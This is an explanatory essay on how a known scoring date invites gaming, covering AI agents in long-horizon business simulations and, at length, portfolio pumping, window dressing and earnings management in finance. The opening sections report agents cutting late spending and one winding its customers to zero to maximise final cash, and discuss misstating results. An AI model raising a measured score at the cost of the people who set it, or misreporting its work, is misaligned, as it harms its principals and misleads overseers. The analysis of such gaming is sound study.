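# Gaming a fixed scoring date: evidence from finance and from long-horizon AI agents

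## How a known scoring date changes what it pays to do

A scoring date, or deadline, is a moment known in advance at which someone measures performance, such as the last trading day of a quarter or the close of a company's financial year. Anyone who knows the date can try to raise that day's figure in ways that make later figures worse. This is an old problem among fund managers, company executives and banks, and it now also arises with AI systems that work towards a single goal for a long time.

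Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, spent 500 simulated days running a small software company. On day 469 it wrote a program to forecast the company's cash over the weeks that remained. The program included a plan for operations spending, the budget that pays for customer support and keeps the service from failing: $35,000 in the first week, $28,000 in each of the next two, then $14,000, then $7,000. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, who set up the test, graded the agent on one number, the company's cash at the end. Support money spent in the last week mostly helps to keep customers who would pay later, and there was no later. (The forecast also had the customer base shrinking, which would justify part of the cut by itself.)

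Fable 5 was working as a long-horizon agent, which is an AI system, usually run on a language model, that takes hundreds or thousands of actions towards one goal. The horizon is the time between the start of the task and its scoring date. Chen and colleagues started each agent with $1 million and no customers, and gave it a company database and 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices and buying advertising. The agents often paid costs immediately but got the resulting revenue, reputation or finished research weeks later. The deadline matters because of this delay, since the last day would be like any other if every action brought its benefits the same day.

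### How a score is read at a deadline

Cash on the last day is a snapshot measure, a score taken at a single moment. A company with a given bank balance gets the same score whether it has thousands of paying customers that day or none. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the second-highest cash total in the test, finished its best run with $11.3 million after winding its customer base down to zero by day 420. The deadline may not be the reason, since day 420 was 80 days before the end and another model lost all its customers around the middle of its run.

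How successful a run looks also depends on which figure one reads. *Factory-simulator* (2026) describes a run in which AI agents handled planning and purchasing for a simulated factory. The run ended with a positive profit, negative cash and about 212,000 in bills that customers had yet to pay. Someone who read only the profit line on the last day would see a success and miss that the company had run out of money.

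An averaged measure combines many readings from across the period, and it can differ greatly from a snapshot of the same history. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, built EnterpriseArena, a simulator in which an agent acts as finance chief of a lending company for 132 months. Their score is the company's valuation in the final month, or zero if it runs out of cash before then. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) uses the same simulator but calculates the valuation every month: five times the last twelve months' revenue, plus cash, minus a penalty for using information tools. It then averages the monthly figures up to the point where the run stops. A company that does well for nine years and goes bankrupt in the tenth scores zero under the snapshot but can still get a positive score under the average. Averaging gives the agent less reason to focus on the final date, because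 that date supplies only one of many readings. But this version leaves out the months after a bankruptcy, so a late collapse lowers the score very little.

### Four ways to raise a final figure

Suppose the owner of a workshop pays its manager according to the figures for day 365.

The manager can bring gains forward to before the scoring date. Suppose a customer plans to buy $1,000 of parts on day 370, and the manager offers 10% off for paying today. This raises final cash by $900 and lowers the following week's takings by $1,000.

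The manager can push costs past the scoring date by putting off maintenance or by paying a bill on day 366 that was due on day 364. The owner eventually faces a breakdown or a late fee.

A business can inflate the measurement itself with hardly any change to its operations. Suppose the workshop values its 1,000 steel bars at the most recent purchase price, $10. If it then overpays by $2, buying one more bar at $12, the recorded value of the bars it already has rises by $2,000. Some fund managers do much the same on the last day of a quarter, when they buy more of a stock they already own just before the market closes.

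The manager can also briefly change what the workshop owns or owes. If the owner checks its debt on day 365, the manager can repay the overdraft that morning and draw it again on day 366. The recorded debt of zero is accurate for that day but a poor guide to the debt on the other 364.

The scope for such gaming depends on how the score is calculated. The EnterpriseArena valuation, as *Procedural Graphs* gives it, has no term for debt. A loan that arrives before the final month therefore adds its full amount to the company's cash, and repayments due after the end don't reduce the score. Loans in the simulator take one to six months to arrive, so an agent would have to apply early enough. The formula alone doesn't show whether agents exploit this.

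### When a late investment pays

Pushing costs past the date often just means not investing. Suppose an investment costs *c* at time *t* and returns *r* a day from the next day onwards. A score taken at time *T* includes the whole cost but only *T* − *t* days of returns. So the investment raises the score only if

*r*(*T* − *t*) > *c*

If a machine gets a $300 repair on day 360 that saves $20 a day from day 361, the repair will have saved only $100 by day 365, so it lowers that day's score by $200. Over a full year of running, it would save $7,300, more than twenty-four times its cost. With 15 days left, the savings only equal the $300 cost, so an agent that cares only about the score has no reason to make this repair after day 349.

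"Wind-down" is a general term for ceasing to invest, restock or maintain as the scoring date approaches, because the returns would come too late to count towards the score.

The longer an investment takes to start working, the earlier a company has to make it to profit by the scoring date. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) put eight companies, most of them run by AI agents, into one simulated market for 500 days. Moving from the smallest plant to the next size up costs $12,000, takes 21 days to build, and adds capacity for 30 more units a day along with $130 a day of overhead. If every extra unit sells at a margin of $27, the starting margin on the mid-priced product, the bigger plant earns an extra $680 a day after overhead and pays for itself about 18 days after it opens. Even under this optimistic assumption, a company that orders the plant with fewer than about 39 days left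 loses money on it by the scoring date. Yan and colleagues write that the horizon creates a "genuine incentive to avoid late investments", and they instruct the agents to compare payback time with the days remaining. One agent evidently did so when it set all its reorder targets to zero on day 490.

The condition is a simple case of a standard result. Hubert, Lolas and Sircar (2025), in *A Mean Field Game for Capacity Expansion Modeling*, study electricity producers who plan up to a fixed date *T*. Write *u* for the value, at time *t*, of what one extra unit of capacity will still earn before *T*. Producers install new capacity only while *u* exceeds the basic installation cost, and *u* is zero at *T* because the model counts nothing afterwards. Since *u* reaches zero without a jump, there must be a final stretch in which nobody builds. For a unit that earns a steady *r*, the equation in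 the model gives

*u* = *r*(1 − e^(−*k*(*T* − *t*))) / *k*

where *k* is the discount rate plus the rate at which equipment wears out. As *k* shrinks towards zero, this becomes *r*(*T* − *t*), the left-hand side of the repair condition. A positive *k* makes *u* smaller and so brings the last worthwhile investment forward.

An agent can work this out on the first day by backward induction, which means finding the best choice at the last decision, using it to settle the decision before, and continuing back to the present. In the workshop, the repair is not worth doing after day 349. Spare parts that take ten days to arrive are therefore not worth ordering after day 339, and a course that teaches a mechanic to fit them stops being worthwhile even earlier. A deadline can thus affect decisions made long before it. But people do not always carry the reasoning through to the end. In the centipede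 game, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing it on. Backward induction implies that the first player should take the larger share immediately, but in experiments relatively few do.

### What a terminal value changes

The repair looks bad on day 365 because the score gives no credit for having a working machine on day 366. A terminal value is the credit or debit that a score gives for what remains after the scoring date, such as stock, customers or debts. With a credit of *V* for the repaired machine, the condition becomes

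*r*(*T* − *t*) + *V* > *c*

| Credit for the repaired machine | Effect of the day-360 repair on the score | Days left at which the agent stops repairing |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$200 | 15 |
| $150 | −$50 | 7 |
| $255 (85% of the cost) | +$55 | 2 |
| Cost of the unused part of a one-year life ($296 on day 360) | +$96 | 0 |

*Finite-Horizon Reversible Investment under Multi-Factor Dynamics* (2026) models a firm that can sell its equipment at the end for 85% of the purchase price, so a late buyer has to recover only the other 15% in the time left. At the paper's discount rate of 12%, and leaving uncertainty aside, a firm with one month to go should buy a machine only if it would earn about 190% of its purchase price per year, but should keep one it already owns if it earns more than about 10%. A rational firm that is winding down should therefore stop buying equipment first and sell what it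 has much later, if at all.

The last row of the table follows a method that energy planners use. *Discounting Approaches in Multi-Year Investment Modelling for Energy Systems* (2025) gives the example of an asset bought in 2040 that runs through 2054, in a model that stops in 2050. Without a correction, the model counts fifteen years of cost but only eleven years of use. The correction subtracts a salvage value equal to the cost of the years after 2050, so an asset bought in 2050 counts for only one year's cost.

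This helps but does not fully solve the problem. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews energy planning studies at national scale and above. It uses "end effects" to mean distortions that make a model's choices more short-sighted as its horizon approaches. Simply cutting the model off (truncation) often favours gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, over wind and solar power. According to the review, the few studies that have checked still find end effects when a model uses both discounting and salvage values. That evidence is thin, and the work cited for it dates from the early 1980s.

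Choosing *V* is difficult in practice. Yan and colleagues credit leftover stock at about 31% of its purchase price and give nothing for plant, know-how or unfinished projects, so an agent still gains by running down its stock. Too much credit causes the opposite problem. If the score gave $310 for every $300 repair, an agent would gain by repairing working machines on the last day. The EnterpriseArena valuation can also give too much credit, because a dollar of extra revenue in the final year adds five dollars to the score, on top of the cash it brings in, even if the customer never comes back.

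### When a wind-down is the right decision

Skipping the day-360 repair can be good management. If the workshop closes for good on day 365 and the machine is scrapped, the repair would waste $200 of the owner's money.

If the workshop opens again on day 366, the same decision is bad for the owner, who loses about $7,000 over the year if nobody ever does the repair. The manager need not have been dishonest or even sly, because the owner set a score that stops on day 365 and the manager followed it.

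Misstating results is different because it makes the figure false on the scoring date itself. A manager might record the repair as done when it was not, or book a sale that never happened. This harms the owner even if the workshop is about to close, because the owner is paying for something that did not happen.

Gaming means raising the score in a way that harms the person who set it. This can happen only if the activity continues after the scoring date and the score leaves out what happens then, or if the reported results are false. Cuts made shortly before the scoring date are not evidence of gaming on their own, because one also has to know what happens the day after scoring and whether the agent's account is true.

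On this view, Fable 5's shrinking operations budget is a sensible wind-down, since the simulated company had no future after day 500 and Chen and colleagues had asked for cash. The same goes for the agents in the shared market, who were told that their sole objective was final cash plus the liquidation value of stock, less the starting value. These runs are decent evidence that current agents can work out which spending will not pay back in time. They are much weaker evidence about what an agent would do in a company that continues, because no company in the simulation does. The fixed end also makes the results harder to read as a test of business skill. Chen and colleagues offer their simulation as a stand-in for running a real start-up, but the owner of a real start-up would care a great deal whether it had customers as well as $11.3 million.

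## Fund managers at the end of the quarter

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and pays a manager to invest it. Newspapers, rating firms and managers' bonus plans compare funds by their returns over calendar quarters and especially calendar years. A fund continues after each scoring date with the same stocks and mostly the same investors, unlike the simulated companies, which stopped on day 500. If its manager has inflated the last day's figure, somebody therefore loses money.

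### How a small purchase lifts a whole holding

Investors in an ordinary US mutual fund buy their shares from the fund and sell them back to it at net asset value, which is the value of the fund's assets minus its debts, divided by the number of fund shares. To value a stock, the fund normally uses the price of that day's last trade. Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (1999) give IBM as an example in *Mutual Fund Returns and Market Microstructure*. If IBM's last trade of the day is at $172.50, a fund that owns 1,000 IBM shares values them at $172,500, even if IBM trades at $172 elsewhere soon afterwards.

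Suppose a $20 million fund owns 400,000 shares of a small company that few people trade, and the price is $10. Ten minutes before the market closes on 31 December, the manager orders 5,000 more. There are few sellers, so the order pushes the price up. The manager pays $10.10 on average, and the last trade of the day is at $10.20. Most US funds calculate the day's value from the positions they held before that day's trades, so the fund values its original 400,000 shares at $10.20 and reports a gain of $80,000, or 0.4%. On the next trading day, the price drops back to $10, and the fund loses the $80,000 gain plus the $500 it overpaid for the new shares.

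This is portfolio pumping, which works the same way as the workshop's overpriced steel bar. The manager has moved 0.4% of return from next year into this one at a real cost of $500. The larger harm is a transfer between investors. Someone who puts $10,000 into the fund at the 31 December price overpays by about $40, which benefits the other investors. Automatic savings plans often buy at month-ends, so this can affect more than the few people who choose to invest on New Year's Eve.

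Real orders can be much cruder than this one. *Essays on Agency Conflicts in Mutual Funds* (Duong, 2008) cites a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. On 31 December 2003, Schultz Investment ordered 80,750 shares of one stock at 3:57 pm, three minutes before the close. The order made up 76% of the day's trading in the stock, and the price rose from $5.90 to $6.30.

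### The last day and the day after

The main evidence that this happened on a large scale comes from Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues (2002), in *Leaning for the Tape*. They used daily returns for 2,829 US stock funds from 1985 to 1997, and published fund indexes from 1992 to 2000. They compared fund returns with those of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on the last day of each period and on the day after. The table gives their estimates for four of the nine fund indexes, relative to an ordinary day.

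| Type of fund | Last day of year | Next trading day | Last day of other quarters | Next trading day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies, growth | +1.74% | −0.96% | +0.87% | −0.83% |
| Small companies, value | +1.41% | −0.30% | +0.59% | −0.33% |
| Large companies, growth | +0.37% | −0.33% | +0.15% | −0.17% |
| Large companies, value | +0.25% | −0.17% | +0.04% | +0.05% |

Carhart and colleagues estimated that, over the four quarter-ends of a year, managers inflated the prices of large-company funds by about 0.5% and those of small-company funds by well over 2%. The prices of small stocks are easier to push up. On the last day of the year, 80% of funds beat the S&P 500, and 37% did so the next day.

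Several innocent explanations don't fit the evidence. Tax can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in March, June and September. Nor can monthly pension contributions, because funds gained only a little at the other month-ends and lost almost none of that gain afterwards. On most days, a fund that did well relative to others tended to do slightly well again the next day. At the turn of a quarter, however, the funds that had gained most tended to lose most the next day. An inflated price at the end of the quarter would produce this reversal, because it would raise that day's return and lower the next day's.

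Carhart and colleagues then looked at trades in the stocks themselves, from 1993 to 1999. In the last half-hour of the year, stocks of the smallest fifth of companies rose over 1% more than in a normal last half-hour. At other quarter-ends the extra rise was 0.26%. The number of trades in that half-hour was 17% above normal at the end of the year and 14% above at other quarter-ends, but only 2% above at other month-ends, which could easily be chance. Trading peaked in the final five minutes. Small stocks fell back the day after other quarter-ends but not the day after the year-end, which is awkward for the researchers' argument. They explain that the usual January demand for small stocks hid the drop.

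Carhart and colleagues found no bunching of funds just above the S&P 500 at the end of the year. They counted 86 funds that finished 0.1 percentage points below the index, 81 that tied it and 74 that finished 0.1 points above. If managers just short of the index were raising their returns on the last afternoon to beat it, few funds should have finished just below it and many just above.

The effect was strongest among the funds that were already winning. The top 5% for the year gained 1.11% on the last day and lost 0.64% on the next, while all other funds gained 0.62% and lost 0.35%. The proposed explanation is that fund companies charge a percentage of the money they manage, and investors pour new money into the very best funds but hardly distinguish between the middling ones. Suppose that raising a fund's yearly return from 30% to 31% attracts $10 million, while raising it from 10% to 11%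 attracts $1 million. A manager who stands at 30% in late December and expects 11% next year can move one point of return into this year, which brings in $10 million now and costs about $1 million later.

Economists call this a convex relation between performance and flows, meaning that flows rise more steeply with performance near the top. It explains the results well, but the link to winners does not appear in every sample. Duong found extra pumping among both the best and the worst performers, though more among the best. Patel and Sarkissian (2013), in *Deception and Managerial Structure*, found it strongest in the worst-performing funds run by one person. Convex flows don't explain that, since a fund at the bottom attracts little money by improving slightly, but fear of dismissal might.

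### The fund industry's reply

In July 2004 the financial columnist Mark Hulbert suggested that funds had pumped their portfolios on 30 June. The Investment Company Institute, the trade association of US fund companies, answered three weeks later with *Reports of "Portfolio Pumping" by Mutual Funds*, by its economist Sean Collins.

Collins objected that Hulbert had compared all funds with the S&P 500. By that measure, some groups of funds beat the index by as much as 0.39% on the day. Compared with indexes of similar stocks, the differences ranged from −0.12% to +0.13%. Collins also pointed to index funds, which copy an index and whose sponsors have little reason to push up prices. Index funds that hold small and mid-sized companies also jumped on 30 June and fell back on the next business day. Perhaps small stocks tend to do well at quarter-ends for unknown reasons.

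Neither comparison can show whether managers push up prices at the end of the quarter. If a few managers push up a small company's stock price, every fund that owns the stock gains, including index funds, and so does every index that contains it. Comparing one of these managers' funds with an index of the same stocks therefore subtracts the price increase that the comparison is meant to detect.

A better test is whether the innocent explanation fits the rest of the evidence. It would have to say why small stocks do well in the last half-hour in particular, along with a burst of trading. It would also have to explain a further test by Carhart and colleagues, who took stocks of similar size and recent performance and separated those that the top tenth of funds owned from the rest. They measured inflation as the last day's return minus the next day's. Stocks in the top funds had 0.51 percentage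 points more of it. An unexplained fondness for small stocks at quarter-ends should not care who owns them. (The test covers only seven year-ends, and the difference shows up mainly in mid-sized companies.)

Collins's stronger point was that proof would require the funds' actual trades, which Carhart and colleagues didn't have. *Do Mutual Funds Manipulate Star Ratings?* (Kim, 2020) reports that Hu and colleagues (2014) later studied the trades of a group of large institutions from 1999 to 2010. They concluded that year-end prices were high because institutions held back from selling, and that buying was not unusually heavy. These results don't fit neatly with the idea that managers rushed to buy. Most of those years fall after the SEC had started to investigate, so the study is better evidence about the 2000s than about the 1990s.

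The Institute also argued that managers had little to gain. Morningstar, a research firm, rates funds from one to five stars on returns over three, five and ten years, so a single day hardly counts. Fund companies generally pay managers on results over three or four years, which should also weaken the temptation. This is a fair point about a typical fund in a typical month, but the ratings have cutoffs, with five stars for roughly the top 10%, and one day can matter a good deal to a fund right next to a cutoff. Kim found that funds near a cutoff earned between 0.006% and 0.014% more on the last day of the month than funds further away, and part of this gain reversed the next day. The pattern disappeared when Kim recalculated the rankings with the wrong version of Morningstar's method, which suggests that managers knew roughly where the real cutoffs lay. Such tiny averages would fit a few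 managers pumping occasionally better than a general habit.

### Hedge funds, and managers who work alone

Hedge funds are private funds for wealthy clients and institutions. In *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?*, Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2013) used US data from 2000 to 2010 to study the 25% of stocks in which hedge funds had the largest stakes. On the last day of the quarter these stocks rose by an extra 0.30% on average, and the next day they lost 0.25%. About half of the rise came in the last 20 minutes of trading, and it disappeared in the first ten minutes of the following morning.

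News about the companies does not easily explain that timing. The pattern was also stronger in thinly traded stocks and in firms with concentrated portfolios, where each dollar of buying has a larger effect. Firms that pumped prices tended to be among the year's best performers, as in the mutual fund study, but the pattern was also stronger among firms that had just had a bad month. Moving prices seems to require only modest amounts of money. Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2011) calculated in *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?*, a draft of the same work, that a 1% price change in the less liquid half of the market was associated with less than $500,000 of trading.

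Ben-David and colleagues add that an auditor would probably miss the pumping, because the funds report their holdings correctly and value them at real market prices. This is how pumping differs from false accounting. The recorded price of $10.20 is real, but it is a poor guide to what 400,000 shares would fetch.

Colleagues may limit the inflation of year-end returns better than auditors do. *Portfolio pumping and managerial structure* (Patel and Sarkissian, 2021) compared US stock funds that had one manager with funds that had several, using 3,929 funds from 1992 to 2015. The inflation was 45% lower in team-run funds than in single-manager funds. It was 36% lower with two managers, 46% lower with three and 54% lower with four or more.

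Because cautious companies may prefer teams, Patel and Sarkissian matched funds that changed from a single manager to a team with similar funds that did not. The funds that changed had last-day returns about 50% to 65% lower than their matches. This is a stronger comparison, although a company that sets up a team may be tightening its other controls at the same time.

Teams pump less partly because good results bring them less new money than they bring a lone manager. But that difference exists only near the top of the rankings, and middling and poor teams also pump less than lone managers with similar rankings. Patel and Sarkissian attribute the rest to shared bonuses and to colleagues who can see each other's trades. They had no data on what went on inside the teams, so they inferred this from the gap that new money doesn't explain.

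### After the regulator began to look

Carhart and colleagues circulated a first draft in June 1999, and newspapers took up the story around the following New Year. In Canada, the pension fund manager RT Capital admitted to pumping at month-ends and quarter-ends and paid C$3.08 million to settle with the Ontario regulator. By the autumn of 2000 the SEC had a task force on the subject. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC probing funds for 'portfolio pumping'*, the task force also considered the innocent explanation that managers might be benefiting from a pattern in the market without doing any late trading. The SEC brought its first cases in 2001, against a hedge fund manager in June and two financial firms in August. Patel and Sarkissian explain that such cases are difficult because the SEC has to prove that a manager intended to move the price, and a fall in price the next morning is only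 indirect evidence of that. In several of the 2001 cases, the SEC's evidence included recorded phone calls or written messages.

Duong measured pumping by U.S. mutual funds from 1993 to 2006, in work that later became Duong and Meschke (2020), *The rise and fall of portfolio pumping among U.S. mutual funds*. For each fund, Duong counted only stocks that beat the S&P 500 in the last half-hour of the quarter and then lagged it the next day. Volatile stocks sometimes do this by chance, so Duong subtracted the fund's average on ordinary days. The result is a deliberately low estimate. From 1993 to 2001, pumping added about 0.10% to the average fund's quarterly return and 0.21% to that of small-company funds. From 2002 to 2006, Duong could detect it only in small-company funds, at less than 0.02%.

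Collins's reply for the Institute was about a day in June 2004, when by Duong's measure very little pumping remained. Collins could well have been right about that day, and Carhart and colleagues right about the 1990s.

A drop after 2001 doesn't by itself show that the SEC caused it. If other traders had learned to expect the late orders and sold when they arrived, prices would have stayed down, but the late trading should have continued. Duong found that unusual last-half-hour volume also fell in the stocks that had most often shown the pattern before 2002, so managers seem to have stopped placing the orders. Exchanges also switched from fractions to decimal prices in 2001, which narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and left less room to nudge a closing price, but a similar narrowing in 1997 had not reduced pumping. The end of the late-1990s stock boom did not account for the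 fall either.

That leaves scrutiny as the best explanation for mutual funds. The threat of penalties seems to have mattered more than actual penalties, since the law had not changed and, as of July 2004, the SEC had not reported any pumping cases against mutual funds.

Some of the pumping may only have moved to other dates or other funds. Kim found that before mid-2002, funds near a rating cutoff inflated their returns mostly at quarter-ends. Afterwards they did so at the other month-ends, which attract less attention. Wang (2024), in *Portfolio pumping in mutual fund families*, describes another method that also appears after 2002. A company's less successful funds buy stocks that its star fund already owns, which raises the star fund's return without any suspicious trades by its own manager.

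The most recent evidence on hedge funds points to a real decline. Cui and Kolokolova (2025), in *Do hedge funds still manipulate stock prices?*, confirmed the pattern for 2000 to 2010 but found no sign of it from 2011 to 2019. They connect this with SEC lawsuits, press coverage and a change in investors' behaviour: a good return at the end of a quarter no longer brought hedge funds new money. If pumping doesn't attract new money, managers have no reason to risk a lawsuit. Because investors' behaviour changed too, it's difficult to say how much of the decline is due to the SEC.

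### Tidying the list of holdings

Funds must also publish a list of what they own at the end of the quarter. Window dressing here means buying stocks that have recently done well, or selling ones that have done badly, shortly before the quarter ends, so that the manager seems to have picked the winners early. This doesn't improve the quarter's return, because the winners had already risen when the manager bought them.

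In an early study, Lakonishok and colleagues (1991) found that pension fund managers sold more losing stocks in the fourth quarter than at other times, as Agarwal, Gay and Ling report in *Window dressing in mutual funds*. This is only weak evidence of deception, because the managers could simply have given up on those stocks.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for funds whose returns didn't match their lists of holdings. Suppose a fund lost 4% in a quarter, but the stocks on its list would have earned 9% after costs if it had owned them from the first day. The gap is 13 percentage points, and a large gap suggests that the fund bought the winners late in the quarter. A second measure compares a fund's rank by performance with its rank by the share of winners and losers on its list. They applied both measures to 59,060 quarterly reports from 2,623 US stock funds between 1998 and 2008.

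Momentum investing, an honest strategy of buying recent winners, would also create a gap. But momentum investors should buy winners throughout the quarter, whereas the suspect funds bought them heavily in the third month. They also did this more in December, when window dressers have the most to gain and can hide among people selling losers for tax reasons.

It's not obvious why anyone would try this on investors who can see the return as well as the list. Every manager would do it if investors fell for it, and nobody would if they saw through it. Agarwal and colleagues think some managers try it because funds have up to 60 days after the quarter ends to publish the list, and by then investors have seen some further results. If the fund has done well in the meantime, investors take a list full of winners as a sign that the manager's stock-picking has improved, but if it has done badly, they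 suspect a trick.

The flow of investors' money is consistent with this account. Suspect funds attracted more new money than other funds with similar records after good results during the delay, and less after bad results. Window dressing is therefore a gamble that appeals to managers with little to lose, and the suspect funds had poor past returns and showed little sign of skill. Their investors paid for the extra trading, and the funds later performed worse. Researchers disagree about how common the practice is. Hu and colleagues studied institutions' trades and concluded that it was not widespread. Agarwal and colleagues answer that only some funds do it, and that company-wide trading data can hide them.

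In 2004 the SEC began to require funds to publish lists of their holdings four times a year instead of twice, which gave managers two more dates on which they had a reason to make their portfolios look good. Xin, Yeung and Zhang (2024), in *Wrong Kind of Transparency?*, found that window dressing increased after the change, mainly among low-skill managers.

### Taking bigger risks after a poor first half

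Convex flows also give managers a reason to gamble. Suppose a fund is well behind its rivals in June, and its manager swaps steady stocks for volatile ones. The fund now has an even chance of ending the year ten points higher or ten points lower than it otherwise would. If the bet works, the fund finishes near the top and attracts new money. If it fails, the investors bear the whole loss, but few more of them leave than would have anyway, because the fund was already near the bottom.

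Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) found that managers of growth-oriented funds who were losing at mid-year raised their risk more than the winners did over the rest of the year. Busse (2001) disputed this in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, finding the same rise in risk in monthly returns but not in daily returns, which give many more observations. He traced the difference to a bias in the monthly figures, caused by the fact that a fund's returns on successive days are not independent. The evidence that losing managers raise their risk is therefore weaker than the evidence for pumping, although the incentive is much the same.

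It's also less clear that a manager who raises a fund's risk partway through the year has done anything wrong. Patel and Sarkissian left risk-taking out of their 2013 study of deception because a skilled manager might take on more risk just to earn a higher return, and because they knew of no legal case about it. Risk-taking also doesn't cause a drop on the first trading day of January, so an investor who suspects it has to compare how much the fund's returns swung before and after June. Busse and earlier researchers disagreed about that measurement.

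## Companies and sales staff at the end of the reporting period

Listed companies in the US publish accounts every quarter, and investors compare the reported profit with three figures known in advance: zero, last year's profit and analysts' average forecast. Bonuses and sales commissions often follow the same calendar. A fund manager can do little in the last week of a quarter except trade, but a company's managers set prices, run the factory and choose many of the estimates in the accounts, so they have many more ways to move profit from one period to another. Accountants call moving profit in this way earnings management.

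### Changing the estimates or changing the business

A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in. If it delivers goods in March and the customer pays in June, the sale counts towards March's profit. These differences between profit and cash flow are called accruals, and many depend on a manager's judgement. Suppose a company has sold $10 million of goods on credit and expects never to collect 4% of the money, so it records an expense of $400,000. If the finance chief lowers the estimate to 3% on the last day of the quarter, profit rises by $100,000, although nothing about the business has changed. If customers do fail to pay 4%, the company has to record the other $100,000 as an expense later.

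IMA, an association of management accountants, calls this accruals-based earnings management because it uses the discretion that accounting rules allow. Real earnings management means making operating or financing decisions to reach a profit figure, even if those decisions may harm the company.

The simplest real method is a discount. Suppose a machine maker is $20,000 short of its profit target for the quarter ending 31 March. A customer plans to buy a machine in April for $100,000, and the machine costs $60,000 to make. The sales director offers 15% off for delivery by 31 March, and the customer accepts. The company earns $25,000 on the machine this quarter and beats its target by $5,000. It would have earned $40,000 on the same sale in April, so the discount leaves it $15,000 worse off.

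The company also starts the next quarter $40,000 behind. If it makes up the shortfall with more deals of the same kind, each one adds $25,000 to the current quarter and takes $40,000 from the following one, so the shortfall grows by 60% a quarter, to $64,000, then $102,400, then about $164,000. Unless the business improves, the managers have only postponed a miss and made it bigger.

Overproduction is a less obvious way to raise reported profit. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million a quarter and sells 10,000 units. If it makes 10,000 units, each is assigned $100 of fixed cost, and the whole $1 million counts against profit. If it makes 12,500, each is assigned $80. Only $800,000 then counts against profit, and the other $200,000 is recorded in the value of unsold stock. Reported profit rises by $200,000 with no extra sales, while the company has less cash because it paid for materials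 and labour for 2,500 unsold units.

Managers can also cut research, advertising or maintenance. US accounting rules generally count research spending as a cost immediately, so cancelling a $500,000 project adds $500,000 to this year's profit before tax, while any lost products would have arrived years later. The calculation is the same as for the repair on day 360, except that the company keeps operating after the reporting period ends.

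An auditor who doubts the 3% estimate can ask for evidence. The sale of a machine for $85,000 is harder to challenge, because it involves no accounting error and a manager can always say that the customer bargained hard.

### The missing small losses

If managers try to avoid reporting a loss, those whose companies were heading for a small loss should succeed most often. The benefit of reaching zero is much the same whether a company was $10,000 or $1 million short, but a larger shortfall is harder to close. Small losses should be unusually rare, small profits unusually common, and large losses about as common as usual.

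Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found this pattern in US company accounts from 1976 to 1994. They divided each company's annual profit by its market value at the start of the year, so that large and small companies could share one chart, and counted how many fell into each narrow band. In a smooth distribution, a band should hold roughly the average of its two neighbours. The band just below zero held far fewer companies than that, and the band just above held far more. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies that would have made a small loss managed their way to a profit. Small falls in profit from one year to the next were also unusually rare. (Carhart and colleagues had looked for a similar gap among funds just below the S&P 500 and found none.)

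The main objection was to the division by market value. Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that this step, along with the choice of which companies to include, could produce the gap. For example, investors might pay $10 a share for a company that earns 5 cents a share but only $2.50 for one that loses 5 cents, because they expect less from a company that loses money. Divided by price, the profit is 0.5% and the loss is 2%. Losses land further from zero than profits of the same size, which can leave a gap just below zero even if no company has managed its earnings. When Durtschi and Easton looked at profits without dividing them, the gap disappeared.

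Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the undivided figures hid a real gap. They split US companies from 1990 to 2009 into four groups by size. The median company was worth $7.5 million in the smallest group and almost $2 billion in the largest. Bands that suit the smallest companies are too narrow for the largest, which can shift their profits by far more dollars and so spread their managed results over many bands. Durtschi and Easton's method also gave nearly all the weight to the smallest companies, whose profits in dollars all lie close to zero. When Burgstahler and Chuk used wider bands for larger companies, still with undivided figures, they found significant gaps in the three larger groups and an inconclusive result in the smallest.

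A different reply seems stronger because it doesn't depend on choosing the right band. If the gap comes from the arithmetic, it should appear in any profit figure calculated the same way. Jacob and Jorgensen (2007) compared profits for companies' official financial years with profits for other twelve-month periods, such as the year up to the end of the second quarter. The companies and calculations were the same, but managers aren't rewarded for avoiding a loss in the twelve months to June if the financial year ends in December. As Burgstahler and Chuk report, the gap appears in figures where managers have an incentive to avoid a loss, and not in closely related figures where they have little incentive. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling*, which uses matched pairs of reported earnings per share to avoid the sampling problem, also rejects Durtschi and Easton's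 explanation.

Gilliam and colleagues (2013) add that the gap at zero disappeared after 2002, when Congress tightened the rules on company accounts. They found no change in the calculations that could explain this.

Durtschi and Easton were right that a dip in a chart is not proof in itself, but their explanation does not account for this one. The estimate of 30% to 44% is less certain than the gap, because it depends on a guess about what the chart would have looked like if no company had managed its profit. Tax may also contribute a little to the gap, because it pulls profits towards zero more than it pulls losses (Beaver and colleagues, 2007). The chart also can't show which companies managed their profit, or how. Attempts to trace the gap to inflated accruals have not confirmed that they are the main cause, so discounts and spending cuts could explain much of it.

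### What finance chiefs say they would give up

For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. They asked what a company might do, within accounting rules, if it looked likely near the end of a quarter to miss its target.

| Possible response | Share of executives who agreed |
|---|---|
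| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | 80% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55% |
| Record revenue now rather than next quarter | 40% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39% |
| Draw down reserves set aside earlier | 28% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 8% |

Real sacrifices top the list, and changing an accounting assumption, which costs the company almost nothing, comes last. That order may be unreliable because the executives answered soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and admitting to a research cut is more comfortable than admitting to a convenient accounting estimate. Still, they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much value they would destroy, so the first two answers are striking.

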